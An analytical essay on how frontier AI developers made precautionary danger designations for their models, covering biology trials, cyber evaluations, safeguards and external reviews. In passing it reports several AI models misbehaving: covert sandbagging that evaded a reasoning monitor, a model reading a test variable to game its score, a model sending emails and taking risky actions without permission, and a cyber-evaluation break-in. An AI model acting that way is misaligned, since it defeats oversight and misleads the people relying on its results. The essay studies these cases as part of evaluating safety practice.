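Holden Karnofsky led the development of the third version of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026, he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the changes, that Anthropic still lacked "compelling evidence" that the risk was high. By then, more than nine months had passed since the designation, and efforts to assess the risk had included a well-resourced randomised trial.

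Karnofsky didn't name the trial, but it was almost certainly the one Hong and colleagues reported. On the day of his post, Anthropic announced the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and linked its mention of an "extensive wet-lab trial" to their paper. Anthropic had also said in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum with Sentinel Bio, two of the trial's three funders. Karnofsky described the results as forthcoming although the paper had come out six days earlier, but he may have written the passage before then.

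His admission is useful evidence because he had inside knowledge and what he admitted doesn't make the company's earlier decision look good. But he was also defending a policy with fewer fixed commitments, and ambiguous results supported his argument that the old thresholds had worked badly.

The trial is evidence against the strongest form of the worry that developers stop testing once safeguards are in place. Anthropic helped pay for a serious test of its own assumption, and its staff assisted the researchers. Participants used Opus 4 without classifiers, which presumably required the company's cooperation. A company that only wanted to keep the label would have had little reason to do any of this.

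Anthropic may have made some of these commitments before the designation, though. It said in the system card published with Opus 4 that it had already funded longer-term studies of laboratory skills and tacit knowledge. If the trial was one of them, Anthropic's support shows that it didn't abandon a study after adding safeguards, which is weaker evidence than starting a new one.

There is also little sign that the result could have changed the label, since Anthropic had published no criteria for removing the safeguards. The company switched to citing "demonstrated capabilities" after the trial ended but before its results were public. It therefore seems to have kept paying for evidence while relying on it less in its public justification for the designation.

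The trial could still improve Anthropic's understanding of the risk, help it interpret quick tests of later models, and give governments better evidence.

### Results about last year's models

By the time the results appeared, Opus 4 was nine months old and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. In a METR (2026) post, one of the trial's senior authors noted that four frontier models had come out while the participants were still working. The organisers added some new releases during the trial, but Opus 4.1 arrived only in the last week.

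Evidence that a model is dangerous carries over to stronger models better than evidence that it is safe. A slow trial can therefore confirm a danger designation much more easily than it can justify lifting one. Because models improve faster than researchers can finish their studies, designations can become hard to lift even if the developer keeps testing in good faith.

The senior author proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, separately from product releases, to check the quick tests that developers run on each model. If a second trial repeated the same tasks with models that scored much higher on biology benchmarks, and novices did no better than before, developers would have a reason to trust those benchmarks less. If novices improved sharply, a high score on a quick test would become stronger evidence of danger. One trial can't reveal such a trend, but it provides a baseline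 for later ones.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. According to the METR post, the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions that developers use as a quick test. The trial took four people more than a year, and finding people who can run something so complicated may be harder than paying for it. Adding another model to an existing trial is relatively easy, so a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as new models appear.

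The post also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, because recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company can then tighten the protections on a model it already offers if a later trial finds more danger than expected. This works only while the company controls access to the model, because it can't add safeguards to copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

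## OpenAI's designations from biology to cyberattack

OpenAI, like Anthropic, began building biology safeguards before it thought any of its models needed them. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* predicted that upcoming models would reach the company's High threshold in biology. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of its reasoning model o3 to reach that level.

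OpenAI classed o3 as below High, but it had already put early versions of the safeguards on the model and used the experience to improve its filters and human review. When it had to decide on ChatGPT agent's designation a month later, much of the protection already existed. The cost model predicts that a developer in this position will accept a designation without waiting for conclusive tests.

### The tests of ChatGPT agent

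The agent scored close to o3 on most of the biology tests. It did no better than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, where the much older GPT-4o had also beaten the average human score of 40%. It was better than earlier models at finding errors in published laboratory protocols, but scored below the 42% median of 19 PhD scientists.

The clearest gains came on tasks that involved finding and combining sources. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any new model, and ten questions is a small sample. But its testers also found the agent better than o3 at working out which approaches would do the most harm for the least effort.

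Some of the testing probably understated the agent's ability. Partway through SecureBio's work, the agent stopped searching and running code, and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of questions then fell below o3's. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse. They rated its knowledge close to a specialist's, but said its errors could still set someone with moderate experience back by months.

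OpenAI had no definitive evidence of danger. It made the designation because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, the agent was slightly better, and the company thought that small improvements could together push a model past the threshold.

This reasoning avoids the mistake of comparing each model only with the previous one, which could let a company go far past a threshold without ever seeing an increase large enough to act on. But it doesn't establish where the threshold is, and it would have applied almost as well to o3. It also makes the designation hard to remove, since each new flagship model is usually at least as capable as the one before.

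### What the designation activated

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier scans every conversation for biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether each response in the flagged conversations is safe to show. OpenAI can ban users who seek weapons help, and it set up a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks.

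Heidecke had told Axios that a system like this needs "near perfection" and that 99% wasn't good enough, and no single layer came close to that. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. The agent responded safely to 87.9% of prompts from biologists who were trying to trick it. If these two layers failed independently, about 2% of such attempts would get past both. They probably don't, because a well-disguised request can fool both. However, OpenAI thinks an attacker would need weeks or months of successful answers and would risk a ban throughout.

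The designation led to a lot of testing of these safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them all. The institute could see the monitor's private reasoning, which ordinary attackers can't. Sixteen biologists submitted conversations 179 times, and 16 of these submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the weakness before release or decided on review that the content was acceptable.

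OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, but it tested the product with its safeguards in place. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took one-hour quizzes about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They averaged 50.5% on the abrin quiz with the agent and 44.7% without it, and 36.9% on the anthrax quiz with the agent and 37.8% without it.

The trial could reliably detect only a large benefit, which OpenAI set at 0.6 standard deviations. OpenAI tested whether the benefit exceeded that size and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. These high p-values are more informative than usual, because reversing the tests gives p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, which is reasonable evidence that the benefit was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations. A moderate benefit on the abrin quiz is still possible. The result supports OpenAI's claim that its safeguards worked, but it can't show whether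 the model needed them.

### The biology label from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also applied the biology label to the GPT-5 series, beginning with gpt-5-thinking in August 2025. It based that designation on a comparison with ChatGPT agent. In September 2026 it still applied the label to its most capable model, Astra, which the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as "precautionarily treated as High". The table compares the biology tests OpenAI reported for ChatGPT agent and Astra.

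| Test | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on five stages of making a weapon | Used | Not listed | None given |
| Virology troubleshooting | Used | Kept | Measures laboratory skill |
| Errors in published protocols | Used | Kept | Measures laboratory skill |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Used | Kept, may be retired | Possibly saturated |
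| Errors in unpublished protocols | Not listed | Added, may be retired | Answers aren't online, but possibly saturated |
| Ratings by seven outside experts | Used | Not listed | None given |
| Quizzes for novices | Used | Not listed | None given |
| Expert probing for help with novel weapons | Used | Not listed | None given |
| SecureBio's outside assessment | Used | Kept | Independent check |
| Protein binding and DNA design | Not listed | Added after July 2025, now being retired | Flaws in both tests |
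| Packaging of viral vectors | Not listed | Added | Measures progress towards Critical |
| Three predictions of unpublished laboratory results | Not listed | Added | More informative about Critical |

OpenAI's stated reasons for changing the tests concern the tests' quality, and none is a finding that its models had definitely crossed the High threshold. OpenAI did change its reason for the label, from continuity with earlier models to Astra's own results. Astra exceeded the scores OpenAI had set in advance on three of the four tests for High. But two of those three may be saturated, so passing them is weak evidence that the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

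The safeguards have also made the High tests harder to interpret. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse many of the questions, so the company reports both the measured score and a score that counts every refusal as correct. On the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, these scores were 63% and 90%, which correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. A score of 80% would suggest High. Astra was correct on about 86% of the questions it answered, so it would probably have reached 80% if it had answered them all, unless the refused questions were harder.

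Testing a version of Astra trained not to refuse would give a more direct answer, and OpenAI's framework calls for this. When the company tested ChatGPT agent, it used such a version for virology and protocol questions. In 2026, it reported results from one for several tests of Critical capability but relied on the adjustment for the High tests. The adjustment errs on the side of caution, which is reasonable for a model that will have the safeguards anyway. It would be much less useful for showing that a model didn't need them.

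OpenAI left open the possibility of dropping the label, writing that further laboratory studies of uplift "may ultimately change this conclusion". Anthropic similarly said it might remove the protections from Claude Opus 4, but neither company said what result would be enough.

Much of the new biology work concerns the Critical threshold, which includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI replaced two tests after finding problems with them. In one, early versions of the model had used a variable's name in the test software to work out how many correct answers each question had. The other scored DNA designs against another model's predictions instead of real experiments. The three new tests use unpublished laboratory results from outside scientists. Astra scored 0.40 on predicting the effects of changes to a human protein, below OpenAI's mark of 0.60, and 0.45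 on predicting which coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells, below the mark of 0.75. It also fell short on the other two tests.

OpenAI says Astra isn't Critical in biology mainly because of these low scores, so it matters whether the model could have underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to sandbag. When it also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. The experiment makes a low score weaker evidence of safety than it was for earlier models, though it doesn't show that Astra held back on the biology tests.

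### Testing a model that OpenAI couldn't take back

In August 2025, less than three weeks after launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models for anyone to download. It couldn't monitor conversations with these models, ban users or stop people from training the refusals away. A High designation would have nearly ruled out the release, because OpenAI's framework requires effective safeguards against misuse before it deploys such a model.

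*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats while it could browse the web. They also trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The resulting models still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had classed as below High in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, gpt-oss might have let people do slightly more than other open-weight models did. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

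This was deeper elicitation than OpenAI reported for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI tested versions of the agent without refusals and tried different prompts and supporting software, but it didn't describe training the agent to be better at weapons-related biology. The difference fits the theory that a developer tests harder when a designation would have more serious consequences for it. OpenAI had largely built the safeguards that a designation would require for the agent, but designating gpt-oss would probably have prevented its release.

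The threat was also different, because attackers can fine-tune a model once its weights are released. OpenAI's framework therefore called for testers to try fine-tuning if the company planned to release the weights. OpenAI might have done this work even if a designation had placed little burden on the company. A company that only wanted permission to release gpt-oss would have had little reason to train it to fail the test, although a superficial test would have been less convincing to outsiders.

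A model somewhat weaker than o3 could still be fairly close to the High threshold, since OpenAI had said only weeks earlier that its models before ChatGPT agent were on the cusp of High. People who had downloaded the model could also later find better ways to train it.

### High capability in cybersecurity

ChatGPT agent could not complete either of two simulated attacks on computer networks, even with hints, and OpenAI classed it as below High in cybersecurity. Later models improved quickly. After further gains in November 2025, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High.

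In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. The following month, GPT-5.4 Thinking became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. With GPT-5.6, for example, it added classifiers that look for signs of cyber misuse in the model's internal activity and used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks. Supporters of precautionary designations hope that later models will inherit and build on safeguards in this way, although OpenAI would probably have improved its defences anyway as its models became better at hacking.

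What the designation required inside the company was less clear. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required, which OpenAI disputed. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. But it describes part of the danger as arising only "in conjunction with" an ability to carry out long tasks without human direction, so a developer could argue that a model without that ability didn't need those safeguards.

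The Hugging Face break-in during a cyber evaluation showed why internal safeguards matter. OpenAI later said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its largest training runs, and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. It also believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. The High designation had produced useful protections, but OpenAI sometimes ran dangerous models without them, including in some of the tests meant to measure the danger.

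### How Astra moved from possible to Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It based this on evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments, but gave no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. According to Mint, a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release.

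OpenAI was already slowing down when it made the announcement. It had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack. The "cannot rule out" decision added a requirement to monitor every use of Astra with tools, whether in training, evaluation, or ordinary internal use. On August 18, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. The attack and the decision came so close together that nobody outside the company can say how much of the delay each caused.

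OpenAI also did less than the strictest reading of its framework would require, which is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It stopped work that fell short of its new controls and continued smaller-scale work that met them. That may have been a sensible way to reduce the danger while learning about the model, but it disrupted OpenAI's work much less than a complete halt would have.

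Within 25 days, OpenAI had enough evidence to replace "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra met the threshold. That decision depended mainly on whether Astra could find and exploit previously unknown flaws. Its perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, wasn't convincing because OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it recalled.

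OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the target software much more often than the company's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

In the most direct test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and told it to break into it. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They told Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and gained full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

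Outside testing provided strong but more mixed evidence. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can exploit flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a general goal. OpenAI's summary of its finding matches the first condition, but the evidence arguably fell slightly short of it. One browser and one operating system may not count as "many", and Irregular's results suggest that some well-defended systems were still beyond Astra.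 Even so, OpenAI had watched Astra do much of what the threshold describes, whereas its evidence in biology still consisted mostly of written answers about laboratory work.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have applied the Critical label automatically to later models. When it released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, it treated both as High in cybersecurity and used the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6. This is some evidence against the idea that labels can only stay the same or rise, though both models are weaker and came out less than three weeks after Astra. A stronger test would be whether OpenAI ever gives a later flagship model a lower label.

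### When a designation led to more testing

OpenAI did more to investigate Astra's cyber capability after its precautionary announcement than it has reported doing to settle the original biology question since July 2025. The burden of safeguards explains part of the difference. Treating Astra as Critical meant suspending work, running expensive monitoring, delaying the release and restricting access to its most advanced cyber abilities. If tests had shown that Astra was below the threshold, OpenAI could have avoided some of this. Finding that a model was below High in biology would have spared OpenAI much less, because it was already running the safeguards.

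OpenAI's conduct over Astra counts against the cost model's simplest prediction, that a developer has the least reason to test when the safeguard is a pause. But the pause was limited. OpenAI continued the work that met its new controls and released Astra two days after assigning the level. Astra is closer to the case in which a developer can restrict a model instead of stopping development, where the cost model predicts that the developer will test and comply with a bad result. Nobody has yet seen whether OpenAI would test as thoroughly if a bad result meant giving up a release.

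Cyberattacks are also much easier to test than biological risks. A model either takes control of a computer or doesn't, and experts could see the answer for Astra in less than two days of continuous work. The laboratory trial in Massachusetts followed novices for eight weeks and still gave an ambiguous result. OpenAI might have resolved its biology designation by now if it could have tested biological risks as quickly.

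Once OpenAI had settled on High in both fields, it retired its capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench tests of High cyber capability because models had saturated them, and it may also retire two of the four biology tests. OpenAI lost little by retiring the cyber tests, because much harder ones had already shown that Astra was past High. In biology, no harder test has answered the question about novices, so if OpenAI retired the old tests without running new laboratory trials, the designation would be based mainly on caution.

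## When tests ran out for automated AI research

OpenAI's biology tests became less informative while the company was treating its models as dangerous, so any error was on the cautious side. Anthropic's tests for automated AI research stopped being useful while it was saying that its models had not crossed the threshold, so if it was wrong, it was understating the danger.

This was the entry-level researcher threshold, which a model crosses when it can do a junior researcher's whole job. The company worries that models able to do AI research could speed up progress so much that its methods of assessing risk no longer work. It also sees this ability as an early warning that models could act independently in other fields.

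### How Claude Opus 4.6 passed the tests

An entry-level researcher has to pursue vague goals for weeks and work with colleagues. Anthropic's automated tests mostly used shorter tasks with clear scores, so they could show that a model fell short of that level but not that it had reached it. In November 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5 had "just barely" reached the scores the company had set in advance for ruling the threshold out. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of those scores, some by a wide margin, according to Anthropic's figures.

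| Task | Score set in advance | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times, or 427 with experimental tools |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 on two versions |
| Build software that helps a weaker model with a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Forecast a data series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | Error of 5.86 |
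| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% |
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Fix difficult software bugs | 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 of 45 |

The model fell about one problem short of the mark on the bug fixes. Applied strictly, the test put it below the threshold, but such a narrow miss is weak evidence, and Anthropic sensibly didn't rely on it. The company concluded that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule out the threshold, and said it would probably discontinue them.

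Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to test the model. A model with goals of its own could use that access to distort its test results. Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. But it warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

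### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic based its finding mainly on impressions of how Opus 4.6 handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 technical employees. Anthropic asked them whether they saw more than a 50% chance that, within three months, better tools and scaffolding (the software and instructions around a model) would let the model take over an entry-level researcher's job.

Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely with such improvements, and two said the model could already do the job. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then counted the result as 0 out of 16.

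Anthropic hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. It said only that it would expect many, from most or all parts of the company. For Opus 4.5, it had surveyed 18 of the heaviest users of its coding tool, none of whom thought the model could replace a researcher. This time it included people from general research and infrastructure, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But people who use a model less may not know what it can do.

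It was hard to get a clear answer from the employees because they saw both strengths and weaknesses in the model. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, and said it sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day with some help. But it struggled to revise its plans, keep track of large codebases and find simple solutions. Their median estimate was that it doubled their productivity, with individual estimates of the gain ranging from 30% to 700%.

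Some respondents thought that Opus 4.6 could already replace a researcher if it had powerful enough tools. The first task in the table supports this view, since experimental scaffolding more than doubled the model's best result. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours, and the model exceeded that speedup only with the scaffolding. The survey question could easily miss this possibility, because someone who expected the right tools to take six months to build could truthfully answer "unlikely".

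Anthropic found that the model had not crossed the threshold, but said it was in a "gray zone" where the distance to the threshold was unclear. It thought it highly likely that models could cross the threshold in the near future. Anthropic's 2025 policy seems to have required it to assume that a model had crossed when the distance was unclear.

### Meeting the duty without accepting the label

Anthropic would have taken on little extra obligation by accepting that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. The threshold requires ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case that the company has contained the risks of a model with goals of its own. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write such a case, called a sabotage risk report, for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It said this would let it comply with its policy without "making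 difficult calls about edge cases".

The promise didn't cover Opus 4.5 itself. Anthropic had published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and thought it could make at least as strong a case for Opus 4.5, because a preliminary audit had found less misbehaviour. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on February 10, a few days after releasing the model.

According to NDTV, the report described how Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission and was easier to misuse when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. The system card had already disclosed that the model sometimes took risky actions without permission, but the report also assessed the risk of sabotage and Anthropic's safeguards against it. In a separate review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting arguments weak.

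Anthropic's promise brought the extra work of a precautionary designation without the label. A company that has to do the work anyway has less reason to bias its finding towards "not crossed". The company also avoids claiming more than it knows. The promise requires only a judgment that a new model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which is usually easier to make than a judgment about whether the model could replace an employee.

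But the promise also weakens the case for building harder tests, as the cost model predicts. Once Anthropic had committed to writing the report for every more capable model, even a perfect test of the entry-level threshold would not have spared it that work. Anthropic acknowledged this, writing that it no longer expected these tests to be "load-bearing", though it still planned to improve them.

Anthropic had other reasons to keep measuring. The next threshold in its policy was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress, and a model that reached it would have needed security strong enough to stop states from stealing it. The sabotage report also depends partly on evidence that Opus 4.6 has limited ability to carry out long software tasks. If Anthropic can't measure that ability in a later model, it will have to rely more on monitoring and on evidence about the model's goals.

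A government or competitor that watches for announcements of crossed thresholds would have learned from the system card that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but would have had to read further to learn that Anthropic was unsure how far below.

### METR's review of the evidence

Later in February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was "very low". The argument rested on the model's limited abilities, and the main evidence for these was the survey. Anthropic asked METR, which had just reviewed the sabotage report, to review the section on this risk.

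METR had more information than the public. According to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI progress. METR also had its own measurements of the length of software tasks that Anthropic's models can complete. However, it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not check what the five employees had said.

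METR's most serious criticism of the survey was that its lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered every probability from 0% to just under 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, Anthropic would have got the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also doubted that employees could answer such a question accurately. It had found in earlier experiments that people are poor judges of AI's effect on their own work, and it thought they would be even worse at guessing what a model they had barely used could do with better tools. This limits how much its own recommendation would help, because an employee who can't tell a 20% chance from a 60% chance won't give a meaningful answer about 1%.

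The survey's wording may have led respondents to give lower answers. Anthropic told them at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. It put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Contacting only the people who had given worrying answers could have had a similar effect, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure and treated this as a minor problem.

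METR (2026) also found a factual error. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five it contacted for follow-up never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly answered a different question. METR thought the accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one gave no direct answer. One answer out of 16 wouldn't change the conclusion, but it matters that Anthropic resolved the ambiguity in favor of its own finding.

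Despite this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It was persuaded mainly by its own evaluations and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research.

That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic couldn't have had most of it when it decided to release the model. METR began the review on March 6 and published it on May 8. Its conclusions didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then. A company can use months of harmless deployment to confirm an earlier decision, but it needs other evidence for the next model.

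METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Anthropic made no redactions. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information.

### The critics' case and Anthropic's response

Zvi Mowshowitz had publicly raised METR's objection to the 50% cut-off three months earlier. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he argued that Anthropic had asked the wrong question, because a company that has to rule out a danger can't do so by finding it unlikely. He thought that even a 10% chance should have counted as crossing the threshold. The 2025 policy supports his principle because it put the burden of proof on Anthropic, but it didn't give a percentage.

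Mowshowitz also suspected that the follow-ups had reminded employees how important it was not to say yes, and asked how many positive answers would have changed the decision. That is a fair question, because Anthropic had not set a number in advance. His post quotes a harsher judgment from Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Barnett thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to halt development temporarily. Under the 2025 policy, though, a model that crossed the threshold needed the security Anthropic already had and the case it was writing, so a halt would have been hard to justify unless that case had failed.

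Neither METR nor Mowshowitz thought Opus 4.6 should have had a higher designation. Mowshowitz considered the release under ASL-3 correct and accepted that the scores as a whole suggested a model close to the threshold but not over it. In the first part of *Claude Opus 4.6*, he added that other developers' systems for making these decisions were worse. Both objected to the method, which might give the wrong answer for a stronger model.

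Anthropic does not appear to have answered Mowshowitz publicly, but it did respond to METR. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the missing answer and to add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements in tools, and it wrote a second version of its review that assumed these changes. METR kept its main criticisms of the survey in both versions, because correcting the description couldn't make the survey more informative.

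### A higher threshold

Anthropic changed the threshold before it had a good replacement for the survey. The third version of its policy, adopted in February 2026, sets the threshold at a model that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. The Risk Report still cited the survey about entry-level researchers, but now used it to rule out that a model had reached the higher threshold, since a model that can't replace one junior researcher presumably can't replace a team of excellent ones.

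This reasoning doesn't cover dramatic acceleration. Suppose that running experiments and writing code take up 90% of a team's time, and that a model does this work almost instantly while people choose what to study. The team could then work up to ten times as fast if it had enough computing power, even though the model couldn't replace any of its members. METR made the same objection without the numbers, and said it was "uncertain" that a model's inability to fully automate AI research was enough to make the risk low.

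Measuring the pace of research directly would address this better than asking whether a model could do somebody's job. By February, Anthropic had started doing this in two ways. It studied how its staff used its coding tool and found many real tasks that the model failed but that would have been straightforward for an entry-level researcher. It also tracked how much extra computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one. The second measure suggested that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year, but Anthropic called the work early-stage and had low confidence in the result.

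METR also recommended tracking research spending and the efficiency of AI algorithms, because both might reveal a change before employees noticed it. It ran its own survey, which it describes as larger and more detailed than Anthropic's (METR, 2026). The survey asked people how much more value they produced because of AI tools and how they divided their working time. Repeating it could reveal a trend, but the answers would still depend on how well people judge their own productivity.

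Anthropic also stopped tying its duty to write about sabotage to whether a model could replace a researcher. In its Risk Report, the company accepts that some of its models meet a different threshold, which covers models that a company relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive systems. Anthropic can check this from its own records, without a laboratory trial or a forecast from its staff. The report covers all the company's models and is due every three to six months, regardless of any dispute about one model's research ability.

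Regular reports don't guarantee regular outside reviews. In the post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that the August 2026 report still covered automated AI research. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an external review of these reports, had not asked for one.

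## How competitors responded

After Anthropic's designation of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions over biological weapons. OpenAI did so eight weeks later with ChatGPT agent, and Google DeepMind followed on August 1 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that tests several lines of reasoning at once. They may have been matching Anthropic, or all three companies may have built similarly capable models at about the same time. Companies that made no designation may have been avoiding the burden of the safeguards, or may have honestly judged the danger to be low.

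Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and sets a lower "alert threshold" to signal that a model may be close to one. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. The company needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level, and added safeguards in the meantime.

Later that month, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported biology abilities that "significantly exceed human expert baselines", but xAI judged that its models generally posed a low risk of enabling malicious use. In November, Google DeepMind withdrew its doubts about Deep Think in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

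| Date | Developer and model | Field | Developer's classification | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biological weapons | Could not rule out the threshold | ASL-3 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" | Refusal training, monitoring, account bans |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN weapons | "More evaluation needed" | Blocking of dangerous answers, monitoring, account bans |
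| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyberattack | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Mitigations and more frequent testing |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Biology and cyberattack | Below High | No monitoring or bans possible on downloaded copies |
| August 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | Biology | Generally "low risk" | Safety training and a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) |
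| November 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | CBRN weapons | Neither level reached | Mitigations kept as a precaution |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Cyberattack | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Mitigations kept |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated AI research | Not crossed, but in a "gray zone" | ASL-3 and a sabotage risk report |
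| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyberattack | Treated as High as a precaution | Safeguards against cyber misuse |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Cyberattack | Too powerful for wide release | Access for selected defenders |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | CB-2 not crossed | ASL-3 protections kept |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattack | Critical | Monitoring, restricted access to advanced abilities |
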